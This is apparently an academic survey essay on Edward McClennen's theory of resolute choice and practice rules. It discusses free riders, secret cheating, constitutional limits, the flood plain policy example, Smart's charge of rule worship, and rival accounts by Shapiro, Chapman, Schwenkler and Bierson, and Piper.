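Piper says that if resolute choice is rational only when it benefits the person over time, a free rider such as a tax evader may find that the gains from cheating outweigh whatever is lost by breaking earlier commitments. Piper therefore separates the rationality of resolute choice from its benefits and argues that broken promises leave free riders internally divided. This may be true of someone who sincerely agreed to pay, but it is harder to apply to someone who planned from the start to cheat and has consistently followed that plan.

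Even a group of willing cooperators has to agree on terms, since there may be many ways of sharing the burdens that leave everyone better off. McClennen says in the 1993 paper that his account is incomplete without a theory of bargaining. In *Rethinking rational cooperation*, McClennen (1998) observes that bargains based on the parties' power to threaten one another tend to produce conflicts that hurt everyone, but he still leaves the bargaining problem for another occasion.

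### Uncertainty, secrecy and retaliation

McClennen's cooperators are willing to do their part only when they have good grounds to expect that others will do theirs. Outside ideal conditions they may lack those grounds, because some people may not be rational, or because everyone may be rational without knowing that the others are. McClennen concedes that cooperation is then hard to achieve and that people have to proceed cautiously.

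The first game shows how little doubt is needed to prevent cooperation, if its numbers measure how much the players value each result. B should cooperate in return only if he thinks the chance that A will keep cooperating is better than one in three. A is sure of getting 3 if she opts out, so even if she intends to cooperate to the end, she should begin only if she thinks B is more likely than not to trust her. A trustworthy A and a willing B can therefore still end up with 3 each.

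McClennen argues that being able to act in secret makes no difference if people still have common knowledge of each other's rationality. He adapts the story of Gyges in Plato's *Republic*, who uses a ring that makes him invisible to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. In McClennen's version, everybody has a ring and loses more from other people's rings than they gain from their own. He considers this a fair description of ordinary life, in which all of us can sometimes act unseen. With that common knowledge, either it is rational for everyone to use the ring, and they all know what to expect, or it is rational for everyone to refrain, and they have all the assurance they need.

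That argument leaves open which of the two it is. McClennen gets his answer from the prisoner's dilemma, where he admits to giving up dominance, since each person does better by using the ring whatever the others do. Secrecy also makes the assumption of common knowledge harder to accept, because people usually learn whom they can trust by seeing who did what, and the rings prevent that.

The case is harder when only some people can cheat unseen. In the group of ten, those who keep the rule gain nothing once six others break it, and they lose 1 unit each once seven do. If seven people can cheat in secret and all do, the other three have reason to stop cooperating, and the cheats lose their benefits too. McClennen concludes that being able to cheat unseen does not by itself make cheating rational. But if only three people can cheat in secret, the other seven may do better to keep following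 the rule, and the three can benefit from it without keeping it themselves. McClennen admits that cheating may then seem rational.

McClennen answers that the victims can put more resources into finding cheats and even cultivate a special hostility toward them. Tracking down one cheat may take more resources than it recovers, so a person who judged each case separately would often not pursue it. A settled disposition to retaliate can still be worth having, because it makes cheats more likely to be caught and raises the penalty when they are. Cooperators can also deal mainly with one another and exclude exploiters. He claims only that these measures reduce the number of situations in which people gain by cheating, and some such situations may remain.

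McClennen still denies that a typical member of the group should learn to look like a cooperator while planning to cheat whenever it is safe, since everyone would be worse off if everyone did this. This is reasonable advice for a typical member. But the people in the hard case aren't typical, because they can do something the others can't, and they can cheat without expecting everyone else to do the same.

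McClennen thinks that stable societies are usually in a better position than these cases suggest. People deal with one another repeatedly, they can see most violations, and nobody knows which encounter will be the last. He expects a society to begin with ordinary enforcement, which builds up a history of cooperation. As people come to appreciate what they gain from cooperating, they can gradually drop the costly policing and follow the rules on principle. He also hopes that teaching people about resolute choice would speed this up, and that principled cooperation, being cheaper, would replace the policed kind through ordinary competition.

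He calls this an optimistic projection and offers no historical case of it. Compliance under enforcement is also ambiguous evidence, because committed cooperators and prudent cheats behave alike while someone is watching. A society could help tell them apart by relaxing enforcement gradually, and could restore it if violations increased. But standard theory already allows for cooperation when people meet repeatedly and can see and punish violations. McClennen's account would add to this only if people kept following the rules after the threat of punishment had gone.

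## Does this justify refusing to decide case by case?

Rawls described people who give up deciding each case on its merits, but he did not explain why someone who cares only about consequences would actually do this. In the 1993 paper, McClennen uses resolute choice to explain why. A resolute person weighs consequences when she chooses a plan, and at each later step she asks whether an option fits the plan. Likewise, people in a practice weigh consequences when they set up or change the rules, and otherwise they do what the rules require.

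McClennen notes that this parallel holds even if an earlier self simply imposes a regimen on a later one, leaving aside whether there is a good reason to do so. He finds that reason in what people gain, adapting Rawls's remark that deciding case by case leads to confusion and that people who try to coordinate by predicting one another will fail. People who need to settle part of the future in advance therefore agree on a scheme, and this scheme is a practice.

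Rawls was describing people who decide on utilitarian grounds, so they share an aim and mainly need to coordinate. McClennen applies Rawls's remark to people who each pursue their own concerns, and some of them may still want to exploit a scheme that ends their confusion. The remark explains why they would want a practice, but McClennen also needs his more disputed argument about the prisoner's dilemma to explain why they would keep to it.

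The 1997 article has the same aim. Piper quotes a phrase from page 215 about a "secure footing" for a rational commitment to practice rules, and the 1993 paper uses similar words. McClennen calls his position rule consequentialism, which can mislead because the term usually refers to a moral theory, while he is asking what it is rational to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) explains that the moral theory, in its full form, selects rules solely by how good their consequences are and then uses them to determine which acts are wrong.

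### Where the comparison with baseball stops

People can steal a base only in a game of baseball, but many practices govern acts that people could perform anyway. Even if there were no traffic laws, a driver at an empty crossing could stop or drive on, and she could work out which was better. McClennen accepts this about practices outside games, but says that the rule still comes before the case because it changes the problem a person faces. Without a red light, the driver would only have to consider whether anyone was coming. Once there is one, she has to consider what it requires, and some facts that would otherwise have settled the matter no longer do.

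A batter can't get a fourth strike by ignoring the rule, but a driver who ignores a red light gets home sooner. McClennen therefore still has to show that stopping is rational.

He also says that the practice that matters is the one actually in effect, even if a different one would have been better. The driver may be right that the town should replace the lights with a roundabout. But other drivers are relying on the lights, and she can't get the benefits of a roundabout by driving as if there were one. The same is true of a single person's plan. Irene may remember at dinner that another diet would have suited her better, but she avoided the dentist because she expected to keep to this one.

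### Constitutional limits and economic policy

McClennen applies his argument mainly to constitutions, drawing on the economist James Buchanan. People who enter politics together need assurance that a coalition with enough votes won't override certain of their concerns. He argues that constitutional limits get their authority mainly from this need, so they must constrain what a legislature may do, because cautionary advice alone would give no assurance.

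If a constitution forbids detention without trial, legislators may argue that the limit is too strict and amend it by the agreed procedure. They may not set it aside for one suspect on the grounds that detaining this person would serve the public better. An amendment openly changes the rule for later cases too, while an override leaves the rule in place but makes its protection depend on what the majority thinks each time.

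Rawls says that someone who questions a rule of a practice moves from the office of participant to that of reformer. In a note on the deathbed promise, he leaves aside whether the son has any right to make that move. A constitution can settle this for legislators by stating when and how they may act as reformers.

McClennen thinks people must refrain from rent-seeking and be ready to resist it in others, even when everyone follows the amendment procedure. By rent-seeking he means using one's influence to change the rules to one's own advantage and other people's disadvantage. Otherwise a majority that couldn't override a limit could amend it whenever that benefited its members, and the limit would give little assurance.

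McClennen makes a similar argument about policy, using *Rules Rather than Discretion*, a 1977 article by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. In one of their examples, it would be best if nobody built on a flood plain, so the government announces that it will not pay for flood protection. But people know that once houses are there, protecting them will look like the best policy, so they build. An official who always chooses whatever policy is best at the time therefore ends up paying for levees to protect houses on the flood plain. Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments often do better with binding rules than with discretion.

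McClennen also argues that if a society gains by having its officials precommit to a policy, it gains even more by having officials who carry the policy out resolutely. This is the same argument as in the case of Irene and the dentist, but it is harder to apply to governments. Someone deciding whether to build needs to believe that officials will refuse to pay ten years from now, when different people may hold office. That person can't inspect a future official's character the way they can read a law that binds the government.

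The example also raises the problem of what officials should do if the threat fails and some people build anyway. McClennen says that threats are more likely to work when whoever makes them is known to be able to carry them out even after they fail. He disagreed with Buchanan about a problem of this type in the 1970s, and he describes his new position as a retreat from his earlier view. Gauthier's condition that the general policy of making threats must have been beneficial overall seems necessary here. If the policy has never kept anyone off the flood plain, its supposed benefits give officials no reason to let the houses flood.

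### The charge of rule worship

The hardest case for McClennen is one in which everyone can see that breaking the rule this once would serve its purpose better. J. J. C. Smart used this kind of case against rule utilitarians in the 1950s. If we have worked out the consequences, are completely confident in our calculation, and know that breaking the rule will prevent some misery, then Smart says we are treating the rule as a kind of idol if we still keep it. The legal theorist Hurd (2005) similarly thinks that there are many good reasons to follow social and legal rules, but that following one is rational only if we are confident that the balance of reasons supports it, and that the rule's existence is not itself one of those reasons.

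McClennen replies that the people he describes are not "rule bound" in a way that someone who cares about consequences could criticize. They accept constraints because constraints give them more power to pursue their own projects. This is a good answer to someone who asks why they have rules at all, but Smart could agree with it and still ask why they should keep the rule today, the same difficulty that arose with Irene's dinner.

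McClennen's resolute person can abandon a plan in light of new information, which removes some of the hard cases. If legislators limited public borrowing because they expected a long peace, and a war breaks out, they have learned something that bears on whether the limit was wise. But legislators who forbid detention without trial already know there will be frightening weeks when detaining a suspect looks best. When such a week arrives, they learn its timing, but not that the ban was a mistake. If learning that today's case favors breaking the rule counted as new information, every practice rule would become a maxim again.

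Built-in exceptions further reduce the need to decide case by case. Rawls says that a particular case can't be an exception to a practice rule, because an exception is a further specification of the rule. For example, traffic law can let all ambulances answering a call go through red lights. Other drivers can recognize an ambulance and allow for it, but they couldn't do this if the exception covered anyone who thought it best on the whole to drive on.

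Some hard cases remain because people expected cases like them, yet no exception covers them. The driver at the empty crossing may be one. McClennen's own standard, mutual advantage, seems to support Smart. A group might set a rule aside whenever all its members know that doing so would make every one of them better off. If they are never wrong about this, it is hard to see how they could do worse than a group that always keeps the rule.

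In the flood plain case, an exception that helps everyone on the day can make them worse off overall. Once people have built houses there, everyone might prefer that the government pay for levees, including the taxpayers who would otherwise pay for rescues. But if people know in advance that the government will give in when everyone agrees, they will build. McClennen's argument is strongest in cases like this, where the benefit comes from the expectation that people will refuse to make an exception.

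The argument is much weaker at the crossing. If drivers knew that others went through red lights only when the road was certainly empty, they would have little reason to drive differently anywhere else, so a better rule would allow this exception. McClennen can reply that the driver should follow the current rule until the town changes it, because in practice people misjudge whether a road is empty. Smart can accept that as an ordinary reason for caution, but it gives the driver no reason to stop when, as in Smart's example, there is no doubt that the road is empty.

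### People whom the practice leaves worse off

Because McClennen's argument depends on mutual advantage, it doesn't apply to people who would do better without the practice. A harder case is that of people who gain a little from a practice that benefits others much more. Suppose two people would get 2 each without any practice. The existing practice gives one of them 8 and the other 3, and a different practice would give them 6 each. The person who gets 3 does better than with no practice, but has good reason to want the different one.

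In a footnote, McClennen considers people who get a worse share because others can make more credible threats. He says that if they expect the same situation to come up again, it is an open question whether accepting that share is rational. A policy of resentment and resistance may serve them better. So the person who gets 3 might refuse to cooperate for a while, losing 1 unit each time, in the hope of getting 6 later. McClennen's theory allows this, but it also allows the person who gets 8 to be just as resolute about keeping the existing terms.

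The ban on rent-seeking makes matters worse for the person with 3. A change to 6 each would benefit that person at the other's expense, so McClennen's description of rent-seeking seems to cover it. A group campaigning for the vote could face the same complaint from people who will lose influence if it succeeds. To tell reform from rent-seeking, McClennen needs a standard for when the existing terms are fair. Mutual advantage doesn't provide one, because both practices are better for everyone than having no practice at all. He recognizes part of the problem, since he thinks that conflicts between students and college administrators, or between welfare recipients and officials, still raise special problems of justice, even though he now accepts Buchanan's general point about carrying out threats.

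### Other accounts of how rules bind

In *The Rationality of Rule-Guided Behavior*, Shapiro avoids the hard case by questioning whether people who have adopted a rule are free to break it. He calls the belief that they are the "autonomy assumption". On his view, someone who adopts a rule constrains their future self to conform. In his dissertation, *Rules and Practical Reasoning*, he concludes that it isn't irrational to apply a rule when this does more harm than good, because the person no longer has a choice. He argues that people commonly adopt rules they could not rationally expect to follow if they were unconstrained. If rules did not constrain them, we would have to regard a great many people as irrational.

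Shapiro can therefore explain rule-following without giving up separability, since a person who considers only the options that are still open will find that breaking the rule isn't one of them. But people seem to break their own rules quite often. A recovering alcoholic who has sworn off drinking can still order a whiskey. Shapiro's account also makes adopting a rule resemble having one's jaw wired, whereas McClennen wanted to show that a person could keep the choice and still make it well. *Rules and Practical Reasoning* ends by suggesting that people may sometimes be required to abandon their commitments. If so, they must sometimes be able to reopen the question, and we still need to know when they should.

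Chapman, in *Legal Analysis of Economics*, keeps the choice open but changes what counts as rational. Chapman argues that being rational requires meeting certain normative requirements as well as acting on the balance of reasons. The idea comes from the philosopher John Broome, who argues in *Are Intentions Reasons* (2001) that if you intend an end, rationality requires you to intend what you believe to be the necessary means. This doesn't give you a reason to take those means, since the end may not be worth pursuing. In the same way, an intention can require you to act without being another reason to weigh. Chapman finds this kind of rationality in the common law, where judges work with both earlier decisions and rules that can have exceptions.

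This account gives a clearer answer than McClennen's to the complaint that a rule adds nothing to the balance of reasons, because it doesn't treat the rule as a reason to be weighed. But the requirement is easy to escape. Broome holds that people must act on an intention unless they deliberately repudiate it, and that they may repudiate it without any reason. Irene would violate the requirement if she ate while still intending to diet, but not if she gave up the diet as she opened the menu. A legislature could likewise announce that it no longer intended to respect a limit. Chapman would need a further reason why they should not change their minds, and the benefits McClennen describes are an obvious candidate.

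Schwenkler and Bierson, in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, explain more fully what it is like to treat a question as settled. They use the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's distinction between reasons, which point to something good or bad that an act would bring about or avoid, and what she called *logoi*, which limit the acts a person may consider. A chess player who has already moved her king may not castle, so the fact that castling would save her queen is irrelevant rather than outweighed. Similarly, a $1,000 fine for polluting a river costs a factory the same as a $1,000 fee, but only the fine means that the factory may not pollute. Someone who decides case by case ignores this difference and treats every fine as a fee to be weighed against the benefits of the act.

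Schwenkler and Bierson mainly discuss when people may plan around their own weakness, which is close to McClennen's sophisticated choice. They think it can be sensible to eat a small snack now if you expect that you will otherwise buy junk food later, provided that your diet is only a way of limiting calories. It would be a mistake to reason this way about a religious fast. An ex-smoker who has resolved to quit also shouldn't take good cigarettes to a meeting with an old smoking friend in case of a lapse. On this view, whether Irene should call the dentist depends partly on whether she has made a rule for herself or is just counting calories.

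Their account also deals well with exceptions. Schwenkler and Bierson say that such a rule often excludes only certain reasons for an act. If you have promised to attend a friend's party, you can't skip it just because something more enjoyable has come up. But if the party is in a casino and you might relapse into a gambling addiction that would ruin your family, you may break the promise. So people can take a rule seriously without following it in every case, which answers some of Smart's worry. The account doesn't provide a reason to accept the rule in the first place, or a general test for which considerations the rule excludes. McClennen at least offers a reason, and the flood plain example suggests a partial test: whether people would have acted differently beforehand if they had expected the exception.

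Piper departs furthest from McClennen, arguing that resoluteness is justified even when it doesn't make a person better off. In one example, Phoebe has resolved to drive her sick friend Timothy to the hospital. When the time comes, she would be better off overall paying for a limousine, though nothing has changed and she has learned nothing new. Piper thinks Phoebe still has a reason to drive him, because carrying out her resolution keeps her a unified and coherent self. Piper claims that a person has to be reasonably unified to have preferences at all, so this reason doesn't depend on a taste for consistency.

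This would explain why people should keep rules in the cases where McClennen's argument fails, including those in which they could cheat safely. Piper also derives promise-keeping from it, since someone who carries out her earlier choices will carry out the ones she has announced to others. But so much probably does not depend on one resolution. Phoebe could change her mind about the car, remember that she had done so, and explain why, without becoming incoherent. Piper adds that Phoebe should drive Timothy even if she never resolved to, because she committed herself to being his friend and a hired car would remind him of her absence. That reason is more convincing, but it comes from what friendship involves and does not depend on her having made a plan. The appeal to unity also supports keeping pointless resolutions as much as useful ones, so it is more open than McClennen's argument to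 the charge of rule worship.
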